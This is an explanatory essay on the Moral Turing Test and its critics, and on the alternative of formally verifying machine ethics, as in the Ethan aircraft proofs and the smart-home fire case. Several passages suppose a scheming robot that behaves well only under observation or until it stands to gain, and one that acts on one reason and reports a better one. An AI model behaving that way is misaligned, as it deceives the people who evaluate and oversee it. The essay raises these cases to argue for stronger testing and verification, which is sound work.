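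A defender of behavioural tests can reply that we learn the shopkeeper's motive from more behaviour, such as what he does when the tourist walks in. This is right, but it supports a much more demanding test than a conversation. We come to trust people by seeing how they act over years, in situations they did not expect, and sometimes when they think they are alone. Maudlin's point that the same words are weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine than in a person also applies to morality. The comparison with other people shows that behaviour can be good evidence of morality, but not that a short sample is enough or that we should ignore other evidence when we have it.

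### Acting "as if"

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm accept that inner states may matter but argue that an engineer has to work with what can be tested. They set aside whether a robot is really moral and ask whether it acts as if it were. To place this aim, they use James Moor's division of machines into four kinds:

- Ethical impact agents affect people's lives for better or worse without any ethics inside them. Moor's example is the robot jockeys that replaced young boys in Qatar's camel races.
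- Implicit ethical agents have safeguards built in, like a cash machine that blocks withdrawals when the pattern suggests fraud.
- Explicit ethical agents can reason about what is right, at least in a limited field.
- Full ethical agents have consciousness, intentions and free will, as people do, and can be held responsible.

Moor thought that researchers should concentrate on the limited, explicit kind, and Gerdes and Øhrstrøm aim their version of the MTT at that kind. They call passing it only an early step towards an artificial moral agent. Following the computer scientist Drew McDermott, they hold that a real moral decision involves a conflict between morality and self-interest, and that the agent must be able to choose self-interest. A robot can pass the test without that freedom, but it needs some way of representing it, because moral reasoning is about choices between open futures.

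For this they turn to Arthur Prior, a logician who worked on obligation and time. In their example, an agent in situation S0 must choose between two situations for tomorrow, S1 and S2. Each of these can continue in two ways, so there are four possible courses of history. The logic has a handful of symbols:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| F(1)p | p will be true tomorrow |
| MF(1)p | it is possible that p will be true tomorrow |
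| NF(1)p | it is necessary that p will be true tomorrow |
| OF(1)p | it ought to be the case that p will be true tomorrow |

Let p be a statement that is true in S1 and false in S2, such as "the daughter knows about the tablets". Today both outcomes are possible, so neither p nor its negation is necessary. The robot can therefore represent the choice as a real one.

Gerdes and Øhrstrøm then consider rules that connect obligation with possibility. One, which they call the Kantian principle, is OF(x)p → MF(x)p, where x is any length of time. It means that if the robot ought to bring something about, doing so must be possible. A robot that reasons this way will not conclude that it ought to be in two bedrooms at once. Another rule, named after the logician Jaakko Hintikka, is ¬MF(x)p → O¬F(x)p, which means that whatever is impossible is forbidden. That sounds odd, since there seems little point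 in forbidding what cannot happen. They leave open which of these rules a finished system should include.

The logic keeps the robot's reasoning consistent but does not determine which future is better. Prior denied that "ought" could simply mean "has the best total consequences". He thought there was no such total, because what follows from an act depends partly on what other free people later choose. The designers must supply the rules and values themselves, so they again face the disagreement among ethicists.

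They would also need a complete description of the situation. Prior thought that if anyone ever had complete knowledge of the facts and of the moral rules, our true obligation could be inferred automatically. Since nobody has that knowledge, Gerdes and Øhrstrøm propose systems that would work in restricted settings and that designers would revise as they found mistakes.

They illustrate the limits with a scene from the film *I, Robot*. After a car accident, a robot finds a detective, Spooner, and a 12-year-old girl drowning in a river. It calculates that Spooner is more likely to survive and saves him. The choice has the best expected result, and the robot could also defend it by the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits a harm that is a side effect of doing good. Spooner never forgives the robot and is sure that a human would have tried to save the girl.

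Gerdes and Øhrstrøm largely side with Spooner. They draw on the Danish philosopher Knud Løgstrup, for whom ethics begins with one person's trust in another rather than with a rule, and they conclude that every formal system will give an unacceptable answer in some case. The example does not quite establish this, because many people would want the robot to save whoever it had the best chance of saving, and as judges in a cMTT they would count the rescue in its favour. The example does show how much the result of a cMTT could depend on who the judges are. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm also concede that people have to revise their moral thinking when something unexpected happens, so a machine that has to do the same need not be disqualified.

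### Could a machine pass?

Stahl doubted in 2004 that any machine would pass an MTT soon. He based this on a distinction between data and information, which he defined as data with meaning. Any situation contains an endless number of facts, and a moral agent has to see which of them matter. In the case of the old lady, the agent has to notice the skater and ignore the colour of her coat. He argued that no algorithm can settle in advance which facts matter. People can tell because they learn what things mean by growing up among other people and sharing in their life. Computers only process data, so an interrogator would soon notice that they miss what matters.

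He thought a computer might overcome this if it had a body, emotions and the ability to learn, and if people included it in their moral conversations much as they do when raising children. He limited his argument to the computers of the time. He also noted that some humans might fail the test, since observers may disagree about what is moral, and decent people are not always good at arguing.

Stahl admitted that on his account there is little difference between the MTT and the ordinary Turing Test, so a machine that passed one could probably pass the other. Language models, which have no body or childhood, have since passed the ordinary test under the conditions that Jones and Bergen set. Either they learned enough of the meaning of words from text alone, which would mean that Stahl asked for too much, or a machine can pass without grasping that meaning, which would mean that the test cannot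 detect the understanding he was looking for. The ordinary test cannot show which of these is true.

*Passing the Moral Turing Test* takes a more hopeful view. It argues that the principles of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, can explain much of human moral thinking, and that designers could use them to build machines that could pass the test.

*Designing and Applying a Moral Turing Test* (2021) describes a test for a future healthcare robot and tries it on 422 pupils at three primary schools in Seoul. The pupils read about Aimer, a robot that brings sweets to a boy with bad teeth because he asks for them. His family presses Aimer's "dislike" button, and the next day it refuses to bring him any. The boy then tells it to take sweets secretly from the girl next door, and it refuses again. The pupils say what they would have done in Aimer's place and why. A robot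 would pass the test if its answers were similar to theirs.

Comparing a robot with ten-year-olds at least sets a clear standard, and a more achievable one than moral perfection. But the test does not avoid disagreements about ethics, because its designers decided beforehand which answers were correct. They also ranked the reasons on a scale adapted from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, with obeying orders at the bottom, reward and punishment in the middle and social norms at the top. Someone who rejects that ranking has no reason to accept the result. The questionnaire also does not show what a pupil or a robot would do with a real bag of sweets.

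### Is passing enough?

In *The Moral Turing Test*, the philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn (2024) gives the strongest recent defence of the MTT, as a good "sufficiency test" for whether an artificial intelligence can act morally. Passing is enough for a machine to count as acting morally, but failing need not show anything.

This removes some of the objections. A sufficiency test is allowed to miss machines that act morally, so the kind machine that 75 judges recognised is no problem for it. Neither are the child and the dog who can't explain themselves. The claim is also narrower than the one Allen and his co-authors considered, that a machine which passes is a moral agent, because a machine might act morally without being the sort of thing we can blame.

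A machine that passed the test without acting morally would refute Bohn. If the test consists of conversation, such a machine is easy to imagine, since it could give a thoughtful answer about honesty and then cheat its owner. Testing conduct instead makes this harder, but a machine that behaved well only under observation would still pass. The machine also only has to match a human, who may behave badly. If both keep a lost wallet, their conduct is indistinguishable, but neither has acted morally. The defence therefore needs human players who behave well enough to be worth matching, and choosing them takes some moral judgement.

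Another objection is that morality depends on having the right reasons, which a machine could lack even if its outward behavior matched a human's. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, hold that a moral agent must do the right thing for appropriate reasons and by appropriate means. It must also be self-aware and alive, in a broad sense that does not require ordinary biology. They reject any single pass-or-fail test, including the MTT, and prefer to map the many abilities that moral agency involves. They accept that we should sometimes treat a machine as if it were a moral agent even though it isn't one. A defender of the MTT could accept much of this and say that acting morally requires less than being a moral agent, but would still have to explain why reasons do not matter to acting morally.

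Diane Proudfoot replied in *Turing's Test vs the Moral Turing Test* (2024), and Bohn answered briefly in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). The comparison with Turing's own test matters because much of the moral Turing test's appeal comes from it. On Proudfoot's response-dependent reading of Turing, if an interrogator finds a machine intelligent under the right conditions, there is no further fact about its intelligence that the interrogator has missed.

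It is much harder to say this about morality. A charming embezzler may seem honest to every colleague for twenty years, but when auditors expose him, we conclude that the colleagues were wrong, not that he was honest until then. Some philosophers think that right and wrong depend on human responses, but they usually mean the responses of people who know all the relevant facts, and an interrogator with only a transcript does not. Someone who wants the MTT to be sufficient therefore needs either a separate argument for morality or a test that gives the judge far more evidence than Turing's interrogator had. In 2016 Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz argued that no test built on imitation could provide this.

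## Why do Arnold and Scheutz reject the moral Turing test?

Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, argue that the structure of the moral Turing test (MTT) is faulty, so better questions or wiser judges would not fix it. Both worked on human-robot interaction at Tufts University, and they had in mind robots that would take on critical roles among people. Anyone who tests such a robot wants to know whether it will do right in untested situations, but passing an MTT shows only that interrogators could not distinguish the robot from a person.

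Arnold and Scheutz hold that a machine could pass the moral Turing test and still be unfit for the job. It may have passed by imitating people, which involves deceit, and its answers don't reveal how it reached them. It may be able to give good reasons without being able to act on them. We may also be right to hold a machine to a higher standard than a person, so matching a person may not be enough.

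### When does the test begin?

The argument about imitation goes roughly like this:

1. A machine passes an MTT only if the interrogator cannot tell it from a human.
2. In a conversation, it can do this only by giving the interrogator a false impression of what it is.
3. Giving people false impressions is deceit, and honesty is one of the things a test of morality ought to examine.
4. So a machine has to do something morally doubtful to pass, and one that refuses to do it will fail.

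Arnold and Scheutz ask when a moral Turing test begins. Even if an experimenter says it begins with the first moral question, the machine has already been deceiving the interrogator, because its opening greeting was part of an attempt to pass for a person. If it later says that it once broke a promise to its sister and still regrets it, it has invented the sister, the promise and the regret. Turing's machine also deceives from its first answer, but Turing could ignore this because deception doesn't count against a machine's intelligence.

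One defence of the machine's deception is that everybody has agreed to play a game. The interrogator knows that one of the players is a machine, and nobody calls a poker player a liar for bluffing. This may clear the machine of wrongdoing, but it also removes most of the evidence. Many of the machine's statements are lies if they are sincere claims. But if they are only moves in a game, so is "I would never cheat a friend", and the interrogator learns no more from it than a poker player learns about an opponent's honesty from a bluff.

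An experimenter would have trouble treating remarks about the player's identity as moves in the game while taking the moral answers at face value, because many of the best moral questions are about the player's own life. If an interrogator asks what the player did when a friend needed money, and the player invents a friend in order to answer, the interrogator can't separate the moral answer from the invention.

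The charge of deceit is much weaker against the version of the MTT in which the interrogator reads anonymous descriptions of what a human and a machine have done, because nobody has to tell the machine to pose as human. But that version still has another fault of imitation, which is that it fails a machine for behaving better than people do.

### Does good conduct add up?

Arnold and Scheutz argue that imitation is a poor basis for a test of morality but a better one for a test of thought. Each sensible reply adds to the evidence that a machine can think, and pretending to think well comes close to thinking. A player who keeps producing correct solutions to new chess problems can solve chess problems, even if she is pretending in other ways. Shieber's calculation supports this, because a machine that only recited stored replies would run out of storage space within a minute.

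Evidence of morality, they argue, does not accumulate like this, because one betrayal can show that every earlier kindness was a ruse. Suppose a man visits a widow every Sunday for five years, brings her soup and mends her fence, and then empties her bank account. She will think that he was after her money all along and only pretended to be kind, rather than that he behaved well 260 times and badly once.

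We do judge some people this way, but a betrayal discredits a good record only when it explains that record better than kindness does. The theft explains the man's visits, because he needed the widow's trust to get at her money. Suppose instead that a nurse who has cared well for her patients for thirty years lies to a family to hide a mistake. The family may never trust her again, and the hospital may dismiss her, but few people would conclude that she had been faking for thirty years, because the lie doesn't explain her earlier work.

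Good conduct counts as evidence when a careless robot would be unlikely to match it. For example, a robot that does wrong in one situation out of 20 would get through 100 situations without a fault only about once in 170 attempts, so a faultless run of 100 is strong evidence that a robot is not that careless.

A scheming robot might behave perfectly until it has a lot to gain by behaving badly. If none of the 100 situations offers such a gain, it will pass them all, just as an honest robot would. The faultless run therefore gives the experimenter no reason to think the robot is honest rather than scheming, and 10,000 such situations would be no better. But if the situations contained real temptations and the scheming robot gave in half the time, it would resist ten in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

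So evidence of morality can accumulate, but only from occasions when a good agent and a pretender would act differently. An MTT offers few such occasions, because a pretender who wants to pass has reason to give good answers until the test is over, just as the widow's visitor would have passed any test she set him in the first five years.

Evidence of thought can also be overturned. In Block's example, you stop crediting Jones for his clever play when you discover that his moves came from two grandmasters. A bad move would not have the same effect, since a grandmaster who carelessly loses her queen still won her earlier games by thinking. But a bad act may itself reveal that a person's earlier good conduct was a pretense. Arnold and Scheutz have therefore found a real difference between thought and morality, though the flat claim that moral evidence does not accumulate overstates it.

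### The same answer by different routes

Two machines can do the same thing for different reasons. For example, two robots might both leave alone the man who refuses his heart tablets, one because it has weighed the danger to his health against his right to decide, and the other because it has a rule to stop after three reminders a day. If asked to explain, both would talk about respecting his wishes.

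A week later the man refuses again, but this time he has a fever and is confused. The robot that was weighing his right to decide calls a doctor, because in his confusion he may not be able to make the decision. The other robot reminds him three times and stops. Until that day, an interrogator who saw only what the robots said and did could not have told them apart. Arnold and Scheutz conclude that a machine can pass an MTT with inadequate reasoning, because many different processes can produce the same outputs and the interrogator sees only the outputs.

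This objection doesn't depend on whether a robot has a conscience, an issue the philosopher Anthony Beavers raises. According to Beavers (2011), the MTT implies that an inner life of conscience and intention would be enough for moral agency but is not necessary for it. Someone who accepts that implication could still want to know whether the robot in the bedroom is weighing the man's wishes or counting to three.

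A year earlier, Malle and Scheutz (2015) had set out a modest account of what moral reasoning requires in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* They hold that competent moral action requires making decisions, not just imitating acceptable behaviour. A robot making a reasoned choice would represent the problem, look for relevant information, weigh values and probabilities, and choose a course of action that it could revise if it learned something new. They do not require the robot to have free will in any deep sense or to feel other people's pain. If it minimised that pain by carefully considering their condition, they think few people would insist that it was not acting morally.

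Gerdes and Øhrstrøm would reply that we don't see other people's reasoning either, and trust them anyway. But we accept this because we have no choice. A hospital can't observe a surgeon's reasoning, so it relies on his training, record and explanation. A robot's designers, however, may be able to read its program or record the steps that led to a decision. An MTT would make the interrogator ignore that evidence because nobody can get it for the human player.

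The answer works only for machines whose reasoning people can follow. A robot with explicit rules is a much better candidate than a large language model, whose makers did not write out its reasoning. If nobody can follow a machine's reasoning, the MTT has the same blind spot as before, and the experimenter has lost the best way to compensate for it.

### Giving reasons and acting on them

A conversational MTT shows an interrogator how well a machine gives reasons, but not how it behaves. Thomas and Hussain base their whole argument on this difference. They credit Arnold and Scheutz with seeing that a test must examine morally significant action, but criticize them for overlooking the distinction between judging an act and performing one. The distinction clarifies Arnold and Scheutz's point, but Thomas and Hussain do not describe a test of what a machine does.

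Malle and Scheutz give a reason to expect the two abilities to come apart. They divide moral competence into five elements:

- a system of norms;
- a moral vocabulary;
- moral cognition and affect, such as noticing that someone has broken a norm and judging how far to blame them;
- moral decision-making and action;
- moral communication, such as criticising, justifying and apologising.

An agent can have some of these elements and lack others. Young children, for example, notice when people break many kinds of rules but often struggle to fit the rules into their own plans. An interrogator in a conversational MTT can learn about a machine's vocabulary, its judgements and how it explains them, but very little about what it would decide to do. A single pass or fail also doesn't show which elements are missing. Malle and Scheutz expect different robots to need different kinds of competence, and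 they reject a single criterion of success for all robots.

A program that only talks, however, acts by talking. A chatbot that tells a man on warfarin that he can take ibuprofen has done something dangerous. An interrogator who plays a patient and asks for advice is therefore testing the program's conduct, or something very close to it. This seems a good reply, and it saves more of the conversational test than Thomas and Hussain allow. But the interrogator would have to ask for medical advice rather than for an opinion about giving it, because a program that correctly says it is wrong to give careless medical advice may still do so in its next conversation.

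### Acts without reasons

In the comparative version (cMTT), the judge compares what two agents did, so the machine no longer gains anything by talking well. Arnold and Scheutz think this version is flawed because it leaves out the agents' reasons, just as the conversational test is flawed because it leaves out their actions.

Suppose the judge reads, "When he refused his tablets, the carer phoned his daughter." The carer may have seen that the man was confused, or it may have been a robot that phones a relative after every refusal, even when the patient has asked it not to. Because the experimenter has hidden which agent is the machine, the judge will probably assume the carer had a kind person's reason for phoning, even if it was the robot.

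An experimenter could give the judge both the act and the agent's own explanation. This would clearly improve the test by catching a robot with a bad explanation or none. It would not catch a robot that acted on one reason and then gave the judge a better one. Fortnow could not rule this out when ChatGPT gave him the right reason for its choice of pronoun. To connect the explanation with the act, somebody has to examine the process that links them, and the judge in a cMTT has no access to it.

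### A moral test on a hospital ward

Arnold and Scheutz argue that the problem remains even in a moral version of Harnad's total Turing Test, in which a robot must act like a person as well as talk like one. The judge could follow a robot around a hospital ward for months, hearing its reasons and watching what it does, but they argue that this would stop being a test and become action with real consequences. Unlike losing a game of chess, neglecting a patient during an experiment leaves someone without care.

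The experimenters could hire actors to play the patients. They would then learn how the robot behaves in the scenes they had thought to stage, provided it could not tell that they were staged. That would be useful, but staging scenes gives up the attraction of the total test, which was that the robot would face whatever happened in real life.

Arnold and Scheutz overstate the point if they mean that nothing with real consequences can be a test. Learner drivers take their tests on public roads, and trainee doctors treat real patients while senior colleagues assess them. These arrangements are acceptable because the examiner knows who the learner is, can step in, and has a standard of safe driving or good treatment to apply.

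A total Turing Test of morals would have none of those protections. It works only if the judge does not know which carer is the robot, and it judges the robot by how closely it resembles a human carer. On a real ward, the senior nurse would need to know which of her staff was a robot so that she could intervene, and the patients would also have a strong claim to know. The trial could continue once they knew, but it would no longer be an imitation game.

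### No answer key

Anyone can redo the sum that Turing's machine got wrong and find the mistake, but a moral dilemma has no single answer that people can check this way. If a machine chooses what most people would choose, the experimenter cannot tell from this alone whether the choice was right or the machine copied a common mistake.

This applies to dilemmas more than to morality in general. Nearly everybody agrees that robbing a pensioner is wrong, so an experimenter could mark a machine's answer about it with some confidence. But designers need the most help with cases where people disagree, and Arnold and Scheutz cite a poll about one of them.

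*If a death by an autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (Open Roboethics Institute, 2014) polled the institute's readers on a case devised by Jason Millar. You are alone in a self-driving car on a single-lane mountain road. A child runs out just before a narrow tunnel, trips and blocks the way. The car can drive on and kill the child, or swerve into the wall and kill you. Of just over 110 people who replied, 64 per cent said the car should drive on and 36 per cent that it should swerve. About 48 per cent found the question easy, and the share was nearly the same in both groups.

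They also gave very different reasons, which the Open Roboethics Institute reported in a second article, *My (autonomous) car, my safety*. Of the people who wanted the car to drive on, 32 per cent blamed the child for being in a dangerous place, and 20 per cent thought a car should always put its passenger first. Of those who wanted it to swerve, 36 per cent gave altruistic reasons, saying for example that they would always choose a child's life over their own.

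The respondents were volunteers and included 93 men and 20 women, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks. They do show that people can be confident about a dilemma and still disagree. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes a much larger study, the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million volunteers judged nearly 40 million scenarios involving runaway self-driving cars. With so many judgements, researchers can measure preferences far more precisely, but a designer would still have to decide whether to follow them.

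The poll also shows how little moral thought a machine might need to match people. Suppose a program chose at random, with a 64 per cent chance of driving on, and then picked one of the respondents' reasons in proportion to how often they gave it. Nobody could tell from one such answer whether it came from the program or a respondent, although the program had not considered the child or the passenger. An interrogator who pressed it with new versions of the case, as Turing's examiner did with the sonnet, would be more likely to detect it. But finding that its answers were inconsistent would not tell her which choice was right.

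### When the right act differs for a robot

Even if the respondents had all agreed, it might be wrong for a car to copy them. A driver who swerves into the wall sacrifices herself, but a car that swerves sacrifices its passenger. People may admire the driver and still have good reason to object when a machine does the same.

The respondents also disagreed about who should make this choice. Forty-four per cent said the passenger, 33 per cent said lawmakers, and only 12 per cent said the manufacturer or designer. A manufacturer that trained its cars to behave like typical drivers would be making the choice anyway, without asking the passenger or lawmakers.

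Arnold and Scheutz had also helped to test whether people judge humans and robots by the same norms. In *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015) gave 316 people, in two online studies, a dilemma about a runaway train in a mine. Some participants read about a human who had to decide whether to sacrifice one person to save four, and others read about a robot facing the same choice.

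Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice the one person. When the robot did nothing, they blamed it more than they blamed a human who did nothing. They generally thought the human was permitted to make the sacrifice, yet blamed him more for making it than for doing nothing.

This creates a problem for any blind comparison. A human can best avoid blame in this dilemma by holding back, but people blame a robot more if it does the same. A judge who doesn't know which agent is the robot cannot apply the norm she otherwise would. Hiding the players' identities in Turing's game keeps the judge from being unfair to the machine, but in a moral test it may hide a fact she needs to reach her verdict.

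Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2016), in *Which robot am I thinking about?*, found the same difference in three further studies. People blamed a robot more for inaction than for action, and did the reverse for a human. The researchers also found that people seemed to picture a mechanical-looking robot, so the norm people apply to robots may change with the robot's appearance.

People also care about more than how many lives a robot saves. *Innocence over utilitarianism*, which reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, used a rescue dilemma in which the agent could not avoid the choice by doing nothing. Participants judged a robot more favourably for rescuing one innocent accident victim than for rescuing two people who were to blame for the accident.

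All these experiments measure what people expect of robots, not what robots ought to do. People might change their minds on reflection, or might be prejudiced against machines. But defenders of the MTT have to assume that human conduct is the right model for a machine, and these results don't support that assumption.

### Asking more of a machine

Arnold and Scheutz think that when a machine has abilities no person has, we should demand different things of it. Suppose a car's radar detects a child behind a parked van two seconds before any driver could see her. At 30 miles an hour, the car travels about 27 metres in that time. To be indistinguishable from a careful human driver, it would have to wait those two seconds before braking. Turing's machine could give a wrong sum to seem human without hurting anybody, but the car's delay might kill the child.

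A machine can therefore pass an MTT while behaving much worse than it could, or fail by behaving better than a person would. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked Americans to tell GPT-4's moral evaluations from people's. The participants often could, perhaps because they thought GPT-4's were superior. The cMTT doesn't penalize a machine for behaving better than a human, but a car that waited the two seconds would pass it too, because it would have done no worse than the human.

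Defenders of the test could raise the standard by comparing the machine with an exceptionally good human. That would help with honesty or patience, in which some people far exceed the rest, but not with the child behind the van, because even the best driver cannot see through a van. The car's conduct has to be compared with what the car could have done, and no human player can supply that comparison.

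The same case is a problem for Bohn, who defends passing the MTT as sufficient for acting morally. The human driver and the car brake at the same moment and hit the child at the same speed. The driver has done nothing wrong, because she could not have known the child was there. The car had detected the child and carried on, so it has not acted well, even though its behaviour matches that of someone who has. A judge watching both collisions from the pavement could not tell the difference without knowing what the radar had detected and what the program did with the information. Arnold and Scheutz want designers to build machines in which people can check this.

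## Can verification replace the moral Turing test?

Arnold and Scheutz propose an alternative they call verification. People examine a machine's design and inner process, not just what it says and does, to establish what it will do and why. Arnold and Scheutz want designers to make the system transparent from the start, so that it "explicitly represents decision-making based on norms".

Verification differs from testing because it can cover cases nobody has tried. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a lift ever moves with its doors open. She could ride it 500 times, but she would learn only about those 500 journeys. If she instead studies the wiring diagram and finds that an open door cuts the power to the motor, she can draw a conclusion about future journeys too, provided that the electrician followed the diagram and the door switch works.

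### What a machine has to make explicit

In *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures*, Scheutz describes a robot that looks after a patient who can hardly move. The robot has to keep her pain low, and it must consult a remote supervisor before giving her any medicine. One morning she is in terrible pain and asks for a painkiller. The robot knows that the drug would be harmless, but it can't reach the supervisor because the wireless connection is down. It must either break the rule or let her suffer needlessly.

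Arnold and Scheutz want people to be able to inspect every stage of a decision like this one. If the robot gave her the painkiller, its designers should be able to find out about:

1. Perception: it saw pain in her face and understood her request.
2. Assessment: it recognised a duty to relieve pain and a duty to consult, and saw that they conflicted.
3. Choice: it compared giving the drug with withholding it, and decided to give it.
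4. Justification: it gave the drug because the drug was safe for her and the supervisor was out of reach.
5. Execution: it gave her the dose it had decided on, and not twice as much.
6. What it would have done otherwise: it would have waited if the supervisor had answered, or if the drug had clashed with her other medicines.

Separating the stages helps people find a fault. If the robot harms the patient, it may have misread a label or given too little weight to the duty to consult, and these mistakes need different repairs. The last item helps distinguish a robot that acted for its stated reason from one that always hands over whatever the patient asks for.

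Scheutz also explains why designers can't just add moral rules to an ordinary robot as problems come up. Suppose a programmer gives it a list of forbidden actions. The robot may then do nothing, which can also be wrong, so she forbids that too. Eventually the robot faces a situation where every option is forbidden. She could tell it to choose the option with the highest utility, a numerical score for how good an outcome is. But if energy use lowers that score, the robot might leave a badly wounded man waiting for help because carrying him to hospital would use too much power.

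Scheutz concludes that robots need to represent and reason about obligations, norms and values, as people do. But he concedes that it is still unclear what human moral competence consists of, so designers would have to specify a competence that nobody fully understands.

### Self-checks, records and drug trials

Arnold and Scheutz suggest that each component should check itself, so that a camera with a dirty lens, for example, reports the problem before the robot relies on it. They also suggest integration tests to show whether parts that work separately also work together. A robot might have an excellent pain detector and sensible rules, yet neglect a patient because the detector's reports arrive too late. Finally, they want compulsory records of the robot's internal states, which investigators could use after an accident much as they use an aircraft's flight recorder.

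They give a supporting role to tests in virtual reality and tests of subsystems. Designers can run a robot's software through a simulated fire without endangering anyone, then trace a mistake to the step that caused it. A run without mistakes is weaker evidence, because it covers only the fires the designers chose to simulate.

Arnold and Scheutz compare verification with the way we treat autopilots and new drugs. Nobody approves an autopilot because passengers mistake it for a human pilot, and a company has to produce evidence about a drug before selling it. The drug comparison is a good argument for demanding evidence before a system is released, but a weaker one for inspecting how the system works. Doctors prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because trials showed that it works, although researchers still can't fully explain how.

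### A proof about an aircraft without a pilot

*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) reports a proof that a program that makes decisions for an uncrewed aircraft chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan". An earlier paper by the same four researchers describes their prototype, Ethan, in detail.

In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical and that engineers have already checked them against the Rules of the Air. Ethan's ethical reasoning begins only when it has no plan for the situation or the plan it tried isn't working. It then requests new plans from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. Ethan looks up how serious each violation would be, with higher ranks for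 worse violations.

In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and has nowhere safe to land:

| Plan | Concerns it would violate, with their ranks |
|---|---|
| Land in a field with overhead power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), damage to the aircraft (1) |
| Land in a field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Land on an empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

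Ethan first compares the worst violation in each plan, which rules out landing in the field with people. The other two plans tie at rank 4, but landing near the power lines would also violate a concern of rank 3, so Ethan chooses the road.

To prove properties of these choices, the researchers used a model checker, a program that works through every possible run of a system, within a model of its surroundings, and reports whether a stated property ever fails. They applied it to a scenario in which another aircraft approaches head-on. Ethan turns right, as the rules require, but the other aircraft keeps coming. Ethan can then turn left, which breaks the turn-right rule (rank 2); return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft (rank 4); or attempt an emergency landing, which also risks hitting an aircraft, might hit something on the ground (rank 3), and breaks a height rule (rank 2).

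The researchers let the intruder appear or disappear at any moment, so that any plan might succeed or fail. They then checked one property for each of the four concerns. The property for hitting an aircraft, which they label φ₄, is

□(B concern(φ₄) → B others_violate([φ₄]))

The box means "always" and B means "the agent believes". Whenever Ethan believes that its chosen plan risks hitting an aircraft, it must also believe that every plan it hasn't tried carries that risk. For a less serious concern, every untried plan must violate that concern or another at least as serious. All four properties held. The checker explored 54 states and took 21 to 25 seconds for each property.

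These four properties fall slightly short of proving that Ethan always picks the least bad plan. All four would still hold if it chose the emergency landing while it could still return to base, because both plans risk hitting an aircraft. The landing would be worse, though, since it adds two violations. According to the paper, further properties of the same kind could establish that Ethan always picks the best plan, which is the result the 2016 article claims.

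The proof covers only what Ethan does "to the best of its beliefs." If the planner labels a crowded field as empty, Ethan can land on the crowd without violating the proof. In the prototype, the researchers wrote the planners by hand for each scenario, so the labels were correct by design. Ethan also doesn't account for how badly a plan violates a concern. A field with one person counts the same as a field with a hundred, unless somebody has ranked them separately.

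### Proof that the rules are followed

A proof that a machine follows its norms does not show that the norms are right. Ethan's designers supplied its rankings, and the checker would have accepted very different ones. The paper accidentally provides an example. In a scenario where the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway, the text ranks damage to the aircraft as least serious and hitting a crewed aircraft as most serious, but the code printed beside it gives the four ranks in reverse. This is probably a slip in the listing, because the paper reports that Ethan turned off the runway to the left. Under the printed ranks, it would have driven straight on towards the other aircraft, and a checker could have proved that it was obeying its policy.

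Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a real mistake that was harder to see. They worked on a smart home whose program followed the principle of double effect, which forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. The designers assigned a value of +10 to people being safe and −1 to having the lights on, because lights use electricity.

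The next case was a fire at night. People needed the lights on to see their way out. This made the lights, which had a value of −1, a means to people's safety, so the program ruled out the evacuation. The benefit was ten times the harm, but the condition about means applies regardless of their relative size.

Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue that designers need to do more than show the rules to the people affected and get their approval. Each rule looked sensible, and they think many people would have missed what the rules implied together. The system's designers couldn't agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity as a later effect of the lights, so that it would no longer count as a means to the evacuation.

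They recommend checking two things separately: whether the program follows its ethical theory, and whether the theory gives the right result in cases where people already know the answer, such as evacuating a burning house. In another project they did only the first check, proving that a robot obeyed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which they had chosen as a test code "despite their obvious shortcomings".

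Checking known cases can reveal bad rules, but it doesn't help much with cases where people disagree, such as the car outside the tunnel. With explicit rules, critics can at least see what to argue about. Anyone who reads Ethan's list can object to a particular rank, whereas two people who watch the aircraft land on a road may not know whether they disagree.

### Large systems and human pilots

Ethan has only 54 states, but every yes-or-no fact that can vary independently doubles the number of possible situations. Twenty such facts produce more than a million, so the total soon becomes unmanageable, like Block's list of conversations. Model checkers can often avoid examining every combination separately, but Dennis and her colleagues say that how well their approach scales "remains open". Arnold and Scheutz also call verification challenging.

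Dennis and colleagues limited the problem by verifying only the part of the system that makes the decisions. Engineers already have ways to certify the flight controls underneath it, but the decision-making part still has to operate in an unpredictable world. Ethan depends on its designers knowing every phase of flight in advance and on the aircraft being in only one phase at a time. If two phases overlap, Ethan may have two lists of concerns and no way to compare items across the two.

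Another objection is that no human could meet this standard. Dennis and colleagues reply that we trust pilots without a proof only because human behaviour is so hard to predict, whereas engineers can build a machine to meet requirements.

However, airlines supplement trust with licences, medical examinations, co-pilots and flight recorders. If a machine turns out to be as hard to inspect as a person, its owners can at least supervise it and limit what it may do by itself.

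### When nobody wrote the norms down

A large language model has no list of ranked concerns to check, and any norms it picked up in training are spread across billions of parameters. Dennis and Fisher say formal verification of purely learned systems may be beyond our present capabilities. They would rely on testing for these systems instead, which still benefits from a clear statement of what the system should do.

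They also describe a mixture of the two approaches. A system could learn its users' values, write them down as explicit rules, check those rules against standard cases, and flag any that conflict with ordinary ethics. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes applying ethical verification throughout the process of "raising" an AI.

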